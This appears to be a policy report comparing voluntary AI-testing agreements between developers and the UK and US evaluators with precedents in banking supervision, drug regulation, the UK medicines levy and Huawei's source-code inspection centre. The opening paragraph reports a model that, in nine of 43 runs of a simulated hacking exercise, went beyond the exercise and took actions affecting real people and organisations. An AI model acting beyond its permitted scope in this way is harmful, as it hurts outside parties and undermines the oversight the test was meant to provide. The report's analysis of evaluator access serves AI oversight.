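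Trust also proved valuable after a test went badly. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines the transcripts of all nine runs, followed in October alongside an independent report on AISI's website. Both sides had reasons to be defensive, since the company's model had misbehaved and the government's test set-up had given it the internet access to do so. A developer that had handed over its model under a legal order might well have let its lawyers handle the response.

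These cases show that a willing developer can give an evaluator a great deal, but not that a legal duty would make developers give less. Nobody has a good comparison yet, because the EU's enforcement powers date only from August 2026. A law can also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that must provide "access" can do only what the law strictly requires and assign its best engineers to other work, and an evaluator would find it hard to prove what it was missing.

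Another drawback of trust is that it depends on particular people, who can be replaced. Axios reports that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job. A developer that had begun planning tests with Burns would have been dealing with a new director within a week.

### The White House request of September 2026

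At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations without AISI having tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time that AISI had no part in the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of concern in Whitehall and inside AISI. Anthropic's system card does cite outside testing by METR on whether the model could speed up AI research, but METR, unlike AISI, cannot draw on a government's classified knowledge.

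A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and explained, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

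Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, it had mentioned working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, "as quickly as possible". The August incident may also have made the company more cautious about AISI's cyber tests, and the public evidence does not show how much each reason mattered.

The timing made the problem worse. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly links the request to these models. By the time the British public could read about the request, it was too late to test them before release.

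The White House had asked to test models before AISI, but not to exclude AISI permanently. A developer could in principle let the Americans test a model, then the British, and launch after both, but the two governments were competing for the same few weeks. If AISI counts as one of the partners that wait while the Americans use their 30 days under Executive Order 14409, and the developer launches on day 31, AISI gets no time to test the model before release. AISI's testing windows had already been short before the White House made its request.

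The official also told Politico that the policy had been for the Americans to review every new frontier model first. That policy can't have stopped AISI every time, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and published the results on 28 September, during the dispute. Perhaps the Americans had finished reviewing that model early, or the policy was looser than the official suggested.

The request was not a legal order, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have refused it. But refusing would have somewhat strained relations with their home government, whose export directive in June had already shown that it could block foreign access by order. They had a good working relationship with the British agency but no binding obligation to it. They could have complied without acting in bad faith or changing their minds about testing, because a company in that position will usually side with the government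 that can do it more harm.

A binding contract with AISI might have changed the result. Under English law, a request from the White House would probably not have excused a breach, so a company that complied with the request would have owed AISI damages. The company might have paid them, or it might have used the contract as a polite reason to refuse the request. The contract would have been much less useful if the US government had issued a binding prohibition instead, because a court is unlikely to order an American company to break American law.

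### What AISI tested after the reversal

The 11 October report that the administration had dropped its request was unconfirmed when The Straits Times ran it, as representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters. It became credible soon afterwards, when the British government announced that AISI was testing new models.

The first major Anthropic release after that was Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. AISI very probably tested the model before launch. Two days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and entry 6.5.7 in his contents list is "UK AISI Testing". Results in the card by then almost certainly came from a test that began before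 launch.

The entry is numbered as part of the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), and cyber abilities are covered in a separate chapter. The entry is therefore good evidence that AISI was working with Anthropic's models again, but weaker evidence that AISI had resumed the kind of cyber test that went wrong in August.

For OpenAI, the depth of AISI's access is clearer than its timing. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes running the models with cyber safeguards disabled on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had not planted a way in, so a model had to find an unintended weakness, and both models succeeded. The abstract gives no test dates. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after the 17 November date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so testing could have started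 before release or just after it.

AISI had thus recovered deep access within about two months of the reversal. Supporters of voluntary arrangements can fairly claim that the relationship survived a dispute between governments. But access returned too late for AISI's findings to influence whether or how the companies released the models launched in September, though AISI could still examine them.

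### The five questions applied

The table applies the enforceability test to the arrangements and includes a CRADA for comparison. The answers for CAISI's arrangements are provisional because their texts are not public.

| Question | CAISI agreements | UK memoranda | Order 14409 framework | CRADA with an access clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty? | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| Can someone demand performance? | CAISI can ask | AISI can ask | Agencies can ask | The laboratory can |
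| Is there a sanction? | None known | None | None | Remedies for breach of contract |
| Can it bite before release? | No | No | No | Only with a fast court order |
| Can the developer end it alone? | Probably | Yes | It need never join | Usually, on notice |

The voluntary arrangements do not give governments enforceable access. A CRADA is more binding than an MoU, and CAISI could offer one without new legislation. But the developer must still agree to sign, and one that is nervous about commitment may be less willing to sign a CRADA than an MoU.

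An evaluator that can get only an MoU can still ask for terms that make withdrawal slower and more visible. It can ask to publish the text, so that outsiders can see if it is later renegotiated. It can also ask for a notice period longer than the usual gap between model releases, and for express permission to disclose that a developer has cancelled a test. None of these terms would be enforceable if the MoU is not binding, but a company that breaks a published promise has to explain why.

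The events of September suggest adding a term to agreements with evaluators outside the developer's home country. The developer would commit to telling the evaluator within a day if another government asks it to delay or withhold a model, and to keeping a fixed number of days free between that government's review and the launch. The White House might still have got what it asked for, but ministers in London would have had the company's promise to tell them before the Financial Times reported it.

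## Voluntary promises to financial and drug regulators

Financial and drug regulators relied on companies' promises long before anyone evaluated an AI model. Some of those promises have since been tested by a market crash, a failed drug trial or a walkout. Most were backed by a legal power, but the best-known one to fail, in American finance, was not.

### The SEC and the investment banks, 2004 to 2008

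In the early 2000s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares and bonds for customers and for themselves, but it had no such authority over the parent companies of the largest ones. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, pointed out in a 2008 speech that no law required these parents to measure their capital or maintain liquidity (cash, and assets they could quickly sell for cash) across the whole group. A parent could therefore run up losses in an unregulated subsidiary large enough to endanger the regulated one.

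The SEC responded in 2004 with the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A broker-dealer could apply for an exemption from the standard capital rule and use mathematical models to calculate how much capital it had to hold. In return, its parent agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit of the programme by the SEC Office of Inspector General, gives two reasons why they did. The programme offered easier capital treatment, and under an EU directive, American groups faced significant restrictions in Europe unless they could show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group.

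The banks accepted far more detailed terms than any AI developer has in a published memorandum. Each bank's parent company let the SEC inspect its books and those of any affiliate without a main regulator. The parent reported regularly on its finances, had to warn the SEC if its capital ratio was likely to fall below 10%, and had to hold enough liquidity to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. SEC staff met the banks' managers periodically and learned a good deal about the banks' problems.

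In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and lenders stopped lending to it even against collateral. By Friday it needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on Sunday JP Morgan agreed to buy it. The SEC's inspector general then examined the agency's programme for supervising the bank and concluded that it had failed in its mission.

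Bear Stearns had complied with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, so the auditors questioned whether those requirements were adequate. They also found that SEC staff had seen many warning signs. Staff knew before the bank joined that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded its own internal limits. They also knew it had borrowed heavily, that its mortgage risk team was persistently understaffed, and that its risk managers sat close enough to the traders to raise doubts about their independence. SEC staff didn't make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or borrowing. The SEC had also approved four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them.

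The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had relied on informal staff notes and that their outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff. The division also wrote that its safeguards had exceeded international standards but were still too weak for the crisis that came. The inspector general replied that the expert had spoken with staff in detail, and that the division had accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. The auditors did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse.

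Cox ended the programme in September 2008. In a statement published by the SEC, he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked had "diminished the perceived mandate" of the programme and made it less effective. By then the programme had almost no banks left to supervise, because Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

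The audit supports Cox's explanation only in part. Its main findings concern risks that staff noticed but did not press Bear Stearns to address, rather than orders that the bank refused. Staff may have held back because they knew the bank could leave, which is roughly what Cox meant by a "perceived mandate". But regulators with full legal powers also missed the danger in mortgages that year. IndyMac, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision, failed in July. A legal power would have let the SEC make Bear Stearns cut its mortgage holdings, but the SEC would still have had to decide to use it.

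The banks' incentives had changed too. In 2004 they wanted the exemption and access to Europe, and supervision required little of them. By 2007 real supervision would have required them to sell mortgage securities into a falling market. The SEC's main threat was to withdraw the exemption, but that would have forced a broker-dealer to find more capital just when it was hardest to raise. The SEC was unlikely to do this because it could have caused the kind of failure the agency was trying to prevent.

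The comparison with AI testing is weakest in what the regulator can offer. The SEC could offer to relax a binding capital rule. CAISI and AISI have no such rule to relax, and a developer that stops cooperating with them loses no legal privilege. In that respect the SEC's failed programme was stronger than today's AI agreements. The European directive is the more useful precedent, because a legal requirement in one market gave companies a reason to accept supervision in another. The EU could try something similar by giving developers credit under its AI Act for tests that CAISI or AISI had carried out.

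### Memoranda and written agreements with banks

American banks also sign memoranda of understanding (MoUs) with their regulators, and these are no more binding than AISI's. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, classes an MoU as an "informal action" in its *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022). A bank's directors promise to fix a weakness, both sides sign, and the document stays private. The FDIC cannot enforce it in court or in its own administrative proceedings.

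A bank still has good reason to keep the promise. Suppose examiners find that a bank has been making property loans without proper valuations, and its directors sign an MoU promising to fix the problem within six months. If they do nothing, the FDIC cannot sue them for breaking the MoU, but it can start formal action over the bad lending, an option the manual expressly keeps open. The manual also tells staff not to rely on informal action when a bank's problems are serious.

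The first formal step may be a written agreement, which the Federal Reserve's *Enforcement Actions* describes as a less severe form of formal action. It can contain the same promises as an MoU, but *Types of Enforcement Actions* (Willardson and Brunmeier, 2006) explains that formal actions, unlike memoranda, are enforceable under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818). Under that section, breaking a written agreement with the regulator is enough to justify a cease-and-desist order, daily fines or, eventually, proceedings to remove the bank's deposit insurance.

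Banks also agree to most formal enforcement actions. The Federal Reserve's *Understanding Enforcement Actions* explains that if a bank refuses to sign, the Federal Reserve Board can take the matter to a public hearing before a judge. Few banks want their depositors to read about such a hearing, so a private memorandum of understanding looks attractive to a bank that knows one may follow.

A bank's promise to fix a problem is separate from its duty to let examiners in. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* gives FDIC examiners power to make "a thorough examination" and lets regulators take testimony under oath. Every insured bank must have a full on-site examination at least once a year, or every 18 months if it is small and healthy, and regulators made more banks eligible for the longer interval in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden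 for community banks* (2026). The FDIC can charge the bank for the examination.

| | MoU | Written agreement | Power to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it secures | Repairs | Repairs | Access to records and staff |
| Does the bank have to agree? | Yes | Yes, though a refusal can lead to a hearing | No |
| What follows if the bank doesn't comply? | Nothing for the breach itself, but formal action over the underlying problem | An order to stop, daily fines, possible loss of deposit insurance | Subpoenas that a court can enforce, and fines if an affiliate refuses |
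| Is it public? | No | Normally | The power is, the findings are not |

The last column matters most for AI. The FDIC already has access to banks by law, so it uses MoUs only to get problems corrected. An AI MoU has to secure the access itself. Examiners can promptly return to a bank that breaks its MoU and see what it has failed to do, but when a developer withdraws from an MoU, the evaluator loses its best way of finding out whether the withdrawal matters.

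Under the statute, a foreign bank's American branch or subsidiary also cannot get deposit insurance until the foreign bank gives the FDIC a written, binding commitment to let it examine the branch's or subsidiary's affiliates. Congress could require this without claiming authority over the whole foreign bank because it controlled access to deposit insurance, which the bank wanted for its American business. A British or European government could ask American developers for a similar commitment, but it would first need something comparable to withhold, such as the right to sell the model locally.

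Formal action against a bank would usually be too slow for a model launch. The hearing normally takes place 30 to 60 days after the regulator serves its charges, and a contested order takes effect 30 days after the regulator serves it. The process would therefore normally take at least two months, even if the judge and the agency decided instantly. A temporary order takes effect as soon as the regulator serves it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. But the regulator can generally issue one only if the problem threatens the bank's solvency, its condition or its depositors, or if the bank's records are too poor to show its finances. An AI law could allow equally fast orders on a simpler ground, such as a missed test before a fixed launch date.

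A backstop can also weaken while the agreements that depend on it stay the same. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined "unsafe or unsound practice", the phrase in section 8 that supports much of their formal action. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from accepted standards of prudence, and it must have caused material financial harm, be likely to cause it if continued, or put the insurance fund at material risk of loss. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2026).

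The two agencies set 2 November as the rule's effective date. Under the new definition, regulators may find it harder to act against a bank that ignores an MoU about poor record-keeping, because they may have to show that the poor records threaten its finances. Breach of a written agreement is a separate statutory ground for action, so a regulator that has such an agreement still only has to prove the breach. An AI evaluator faces the same problem if its backstop applies only to models that pose a "serious risk", because it may need access to the model to prove the risk. A safer backstop would make refusing access a breach in itself.

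### Studies that drug companies promised after approval

A drug company must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, but rare side effects may appear only after hundreds of thousands of people have taken the drug. The FDA therefore often approves a drug and asks the company for further studies. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* separates these into postmarketing requirements, which a statute or regulation requires the company to carry out, and postmarketing commitments, which the company agrees to in writing although no statute or regulation requires them.

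Until 2007, most of these studies were voluntary commitments, because the FDA could require studies in only a few situations, such as research in children. In the mid-2000s the FDA was tracking more than 1,200 open commitments for conventional drugs. Companies had not started about two-thirds of them, though some of those were not yet due. When a study was late, the FDA could do little except publicise the delay or threaten to withdraw the drug, and withdrawal would have hurt the patients who relied on it.

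Companies had a reason to delay the studies they had promised. A company will promise a lot to win FDA approval, but once it has approval, the study costs money and may well uncover a side effect that reduces sales. Even a company that made the promise in good faith can then lose interest in the study.

In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which millions of people had taken, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress responded in September 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The FDA can now require a company to study a serious risk after its drug is approved, if the agency's ordinary monitoring of side effects would not be enough. The company has to follow a timetable and report on its progress. If it misses the timetable without good cause, it may not lawfully ship the drug across state lines, and the FDA can fine it up to $250,000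 per violation, or more if the violation continues.

The 2007 law quickly changed the mix of studies. The Pink Sheet's *Throwing The Postmarketing Switch* (2011) reported that required safety studies made up a growing share of companies' obligations while voluntary commitments were declining. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists 1,636 open requirements and 386 open commitments for fiscal year 2024. About four in five of the open studies were therefore compulsory.

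In fiscal 2024, however, only 70% of open requirements were on schedule, compared with 80% of open commitments. Of the 316 requirements that the FDA set in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 112 (35%) by 2024, and another 75 (24%) were late. The figures from the 2000s counted studies that had not started, whereas these count studies on schedule, so comparing them can't show how much the law improved matters.

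In the 2024 figures, many legally required studies were late, even though the FDA can fine companies for delays. The FDA has rarely been eager to use those fines, and a company can often argue that slow recruitment is good cause for the delay. The figures do not show that companies take voluntary promises more seriously than legal duties, because the FDA uses its legal power for difficult safety questions and for trials in children, which are slow to recruit, while many voluntary commitments cover simpler work.

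Congress also made the delays easier to see. Companies must report on each study every year until the FDA decides that they have fulfilled the obligation or that the study is no longer feasible or useful. The law required the FDA to review the backlog of older studies every year, assign dates to them and report to Congress. If its agreements allow it, an AI evaluator could do something similar without new legislation by publishing the tests each developer had promised, with their dates and current status.

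Drug studies last much longer than AI tests, which limits the comparison. A drug may stay on sale for decades, so a safety study that finishes after six years is still useful to doctors. An AI developer may replace a model within months, after which a study of the old one would have mostly historical value. An evaluator who is offered testing after release in exchange for a shorter access window before it should expect the developer to care less about the tests once the model is on sale.

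### Makena and the 2022 reform

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve some drugs for serious conditions early, on evidence that makes a benefit reasonably likely but does not prove it. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug helps patients. The FDA could require these trials well before 2007, so they were always a legal duty. Even so, one such drug stayed on the market for twelve years before the FDA removed it because it did not appear to work.

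Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. A confirmatory trial had begun in 2009, but recruitment was slow, partly because few American women wanted to risk a placebo when they could get the drug from their doctor. The trial eventually enrolled about 1,700 women, most of them outside the United States. Its results, published in 2019, showed no meaningful benefit. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo.

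The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. Covis, which owned the drug by then, asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, and got one two years later. The outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily if it could wind down sales over several months, but the FDA refused and in April ended the approval with immediate effect. Covis benefited from the delay because it could keep selling the drug throughout the dispute.

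Congress changed the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is a prohibited act. The law also replaced the long hearing with a faster procedure, in which the company gets an explanation, a chance to meet the FDA commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal.

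An early start alone would not have prevented the Makena problem, since that trial was already under way at approval. The faster withdrawal procedure would probably have helped more, because four years passed between the trial's results and the end of the approval. AI evaluators face the same two problems on a shorter timescale. An access clause needs to set a deadline for starting tests and specify what happens if a bad result arrives while the model is on sale. The model should be unavailable until any dispute is resolved, because otherwise the developer will profit from prolonging the dispute.

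The FDA can insist on an early start because a company cannot sell a drug without its approval. AI evaluators in the US and the UK lack this leverage because developers do not need their approval to release a model.

### A drug whose maker refuses inspection

FDA inspectors visit drug factories to check how companies make and store their products. A company with dirty equipment or falsified records might prefer a penalty for refusing entry to the consequences of an inspection. In 2012, Congress addressed this with 21 U.S.C. 351(j), under which the drug itself counts as "adulterated", the legal term for contaminated or badly made, if the factory's owner or operator "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses to let inspectors in.

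A drug is legally adulterated if its factory refuses an FDA inspection, and the FDA does not have to prove that anything is wrong with the drug itself. Selling an adulterated drug across state lines is illegal. The FDA can ask a court to order a seizure or stop sales, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The same rule applies to a factory that delays or limits an inspection, for example by repeatedly postponing the visit or hiding records that inspectors ask for. A company with something to hide gains much less by refusing, because it loses the sales it was trying to protect.

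The rule also applies to factories abroad. The FDA cannot force a plant in India or China to admit inspectors, but it can stop that plant's drugs at the American border. AISI has a similar difficulty with developers in California. A British law could ban anyone from supplying a frontier model in the UK if its developer has delayed, denied or limited AISI's access to it. AISI would not have to enforce a court order in California or prove that the model was dangerous.

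Such a law would be harder to apply to models than to medicines, because customs officers can't hold a model that people use over the internet or have already downloaded. It would work best against large developers that sell openly to British businesses and have local staff and revenue to lose. It would also need to define "limits" carefully, covering the model version, the safeguards and the number of queries, because a developer can obstruct a test without openly refusing it.

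Political pressure could also limit enforcement. The FDA has exempted some medicines from import bans on the factories that made them, because patients would otherwise have gone without them. Ministers could face similar pressure if hospitals or banks already relied on a developer's models. They would find it easier to block a model that nobody in the country had started using, which is another reason to require the test before release.

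### The UK medicines levy and its statutory backstop

Britain's voluntary agreement with drug companies had a backstop when two large members left. Under the scheme that ran from 2019 to 2023, companies repaid part of their income from selling branded medicines to the National Health Service (NHS). According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing and access (VPAS) media fact sheet* (2023), the government and the industry agreed that the total bill could grow by 2% a year. If sales grew faster, companies paid back the excess through a percentage levy.

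A company did not have to join the voluntary scheme, but it could not avoid repayment by staying out. Taylor Wessing's *Eli Lilly and AbbVie pull out of VPAS* (2023) explains that manufacturers outside the scheme automatically came under a statutory one, set out in regulations from 2018. The government did not need to take a new decision, serve a demand or win a court case to apply the statutory scheme.

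Fast sales growth in 2021 and 2022 strained the voluntary scheme. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘A global outlier’* largely attributes the levy's rise from 9.6% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2023 to that growth. ABPI's *Leading global pharma firms exit UK drug pricing agreement* (2023) puts the total repayment for 2023 at almost £3.3 billion, up from about £0.6 billion in 2021. On 16 January 2023 the ABPI, the companies' trade body, announced that AbbVie and Eli Lilly had left the scheme in protest.

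The manufacturers that left the voluntary scheme still had to pay under the statutory one. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two major drug manufacturers pull out of voluntary repayment arrangements* (2023) gives the statutory rate at the time as 24.4%, with a government proposal to raise it to 27.5% from April. A company with £100 million of eligible sales spread evenly over the year would owe £26.5 million under the voluntary scheme and, with the proposed increase, about £26.7 million under the statutory scheme (a quarter of the year at 24.4% and three-quarters at 27.5%). The real amounts would depend on each scheme's exemptions, but leaving was clearly more a protest than a way to avoid paying.

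The government could therefore respond calmly, and a health department spokesperson said that the voluntary scheme "freely allows companies to leave" and join the statutory one. The scheme lost two prominent members, the department lost some goodwill, and the industry warned that investment would go elsewhere, but the two companies still owed the NHS money. The British government had no statutory scheme to fall back on in September 2026, when AISI lacked models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

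The rates matter as much as the existence of the backstop, which should normally be somewhat worse for the company than the agreement it supports. In January 2023 the statutory rate was lower than the voluntary one, so the statutory scheme was cheaper for companies until its rate increased in April. If an AI memorandum asked for 20 working days of access and the statute behind it guaranteed only ten, a developer in a hurry would leave the memorandum and comply with the statute.

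To explain the exit, the trade body's spokesperson told the journal that companies were struggling to justify a "theoretically" voluntary scheme to their global boards, and that a scheme imposed by law was easier to justify. An AI executive in San Francisco may have the same trouble explaining to colleagues, or to the White House, why the company gives a foreign government weeks of access that no law requires. Some developers might find a legal duty more convenient than voluntary access, even if they would lobby against it first.

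Money is easier to secure than access, however. A government loses little if a company pays its levy three months late, but an evaluator that gets a model three months late has missed the release. The levy is also a single percentage that an accountant can check. A statutory scheme for AI could replace the dates, versions and query limits in a memorandum fairly well, but it would have more trouble replacing the goodwill of the developer's engineers. Even with a statutory backstop, a government would therefore want most developers to stay in the voluntary scheme.

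## Security agreements and source-code inspection in telecoms

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff looked for weaknesses in the equipment Huawei sold to British phone and broadband networks. Huawei paid for the centre under an arrangement with the British government, which no statute required, because it wanted to keep its British customers. HCSEC is the closest precedent for AISI's work with AI developers. Its staff could read Huawei's source code, which is deeper access than outside evaluators have reported getting to closed commercial AI models.

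### How the Huawei centre worked

Huawei owned HCSEC and agreed its budget each year, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led for the government. HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Each needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it, and HCSEC removed those who failed to get it.

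In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded in 2014 by creating an oversight board. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei, HCSEC and network operators such as BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed, and it also led the appointment of HCSEC's senior managers. Every year auditors from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with HCSEC. In the audits for 2017 and 2018 they found only minor faults.

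The inspectors worked with source code, hardware, and copies of operators' networks that they built in the laboratory. Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks. HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. It reported the results directly to the operators. Government teams checked the building's security, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. An AI developer that fears losing its model's weights could ask for a similar arrangement.

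### Matching the code to the equipment

Telecoms equipment runs binaries, which are executable files that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Inspectors who have read the source code therefore need evidence that it produced the binary in the network. HCSEC planned to get this evidence by compiling the code and comparing the result with the binary Huawei distributed, a test called binary equivalence.

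One obstacle was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. It had resent all the packages by December 2017, seven years after HCSEC opened. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* records that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

The other obstacle was that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own software. It used outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same code, and its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. Huawei and HCSEC tried to fix the process for four products. By mid-2018 they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment. No operator in Britain could install that version, however, because it depended on other software versions that British operators' networks could not support. In March 2019 the board still could not be confident that the inspected code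 was the code in use.

The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued that much of HCSEC's testing might therefore be irrelevant to the equipment in British networks. That probably overstates the problem, because HCSEC also examined some binaries directly and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. But if HCSEC had found nothing wrong in a product's source code, that would have given operators little assurance. AI evaluators have the same problem when a developer releases a later version than the one they tested.

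### "Limited assurance" in 2018 and 2019

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that HCSEC's work sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei's equipment. In July 2018 it downgraded this to "only limited assurance". Besides the trouble with matching code, the NCSC had found that many products relied on an old operating system from another supplier. Its ordinary support would end in 2020, although Huawei expected the products to stay in use longer.

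The board repeated its verdict in March 2019 and reported no material progress. HCSEC had compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security component, drawn from four releases. The later version had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating to 2006. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data in memory. Inspectors found places where someone had given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so the code appeared to follow the rule. An outsider who could only send messages to the base station, without seeing the source code, would have struggled to discover this.

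The board added that its verdict did not mean British networks had become less secure, and the NCSC did not blame the defects on the Chinese state. In Huawei's reply (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in the company's equipment. The report could not have confirmed this, because the NCSC's opinion concerned only the defects it had found, and nobody could rule out hidden functions in software that the inspectors had been unable to match to its source code.

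### Why the fixes lagged

HCSEC was good at finding faults, and Huawei continued to fix individual ones, but the deeper problem was how Huawei developed software. The NCSC's predecessor first demanded proper configuration management (tracking which version of each component goes into a product) in 2010. In 2016 HCSEC wrote a report describing many of the failures in Huawei's software development, and Huawei rejected its findings. Later work confirmed the report's findings and showed the same failures across the company's product lines.

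In September 2018 the board tried to narrow the task by asking Huawei for a credible plan to repair one product, the base station. The deadline was 19 October, later extended to 26 October. Most of the document Huawei delivered was a security analysis of the base station's functions, and the plan did not address the scale of the problem. Huawei got four more weeks but made no substantive progress. It also promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software worldwide. The board described this as an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

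The board could do little about this except publish its criticism. It had no remit to direct what operators bought, and Huawei's worldwide reforms were outside its formal oversight. The NCSC believed that in an emergency it could tell Huawei how to repair equipment already in Britain, but did not consider this sustainable. Changing a global company's engineering for one national market was also expensive, and Huawei could keep selling there in the meantime.

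Operators did not always apply pressure either. One installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, because the operator expected to upgrade soon to a version HCSEC could assess. It had not upgraded when the board reported in 2018. Replacing network equipment is expensive, and fixing some of Huawei's faults required new hardware.

Huawei's repairs went better in 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported that year and supplied eight product builds that inspectors could match to their source code. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the circuit boards affected by the old operating system by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% during 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to be dealt with. The Oversight Board still found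 no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering.

Inspection helped the British government find Huawei's faults, but it did not give anyone the power to make Huawei repair them. Huawei did finish repairs in 2020 that were specific and measurable. The restrictions the government was preparing that year may have helped, though Huawei and the operators had already agreed in 2019 on a plan to replace the old operating system. An AI evaluator can expect similar results. A developer may readily block a particular dangerous answer, but changing how it trains its models is much more work, and an access agreement alone is unlikely to make it do so.

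HCSEC's position was also less secure than its clean audits suggested. Its managing director ran it under a letter of authority from Huawei, which lapsed on 21 December 2020 before Huawei renewed it. That year, a contractual matter connected with uncertainty about the coming legislation limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. American trade sanctions on Huawei also covered HCSEC, as one of its business units, and reduced its productivity until Huawei moved it into a separate company. If a developer owns the body that tests its models, disputes involving the developer can disrupt the tests.

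### What the 2021 Act and the 2022 direction added

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 let ministers restrict how network operators use equipment from a "designated vendor". *Designated vendor directions* (2021), the section containing this power, allows a direction only if the minister considers it necessary for national security and its requirements are proportionate. The direction binds the operators, so a minister does not have to enforce it against a manufacturer in China.

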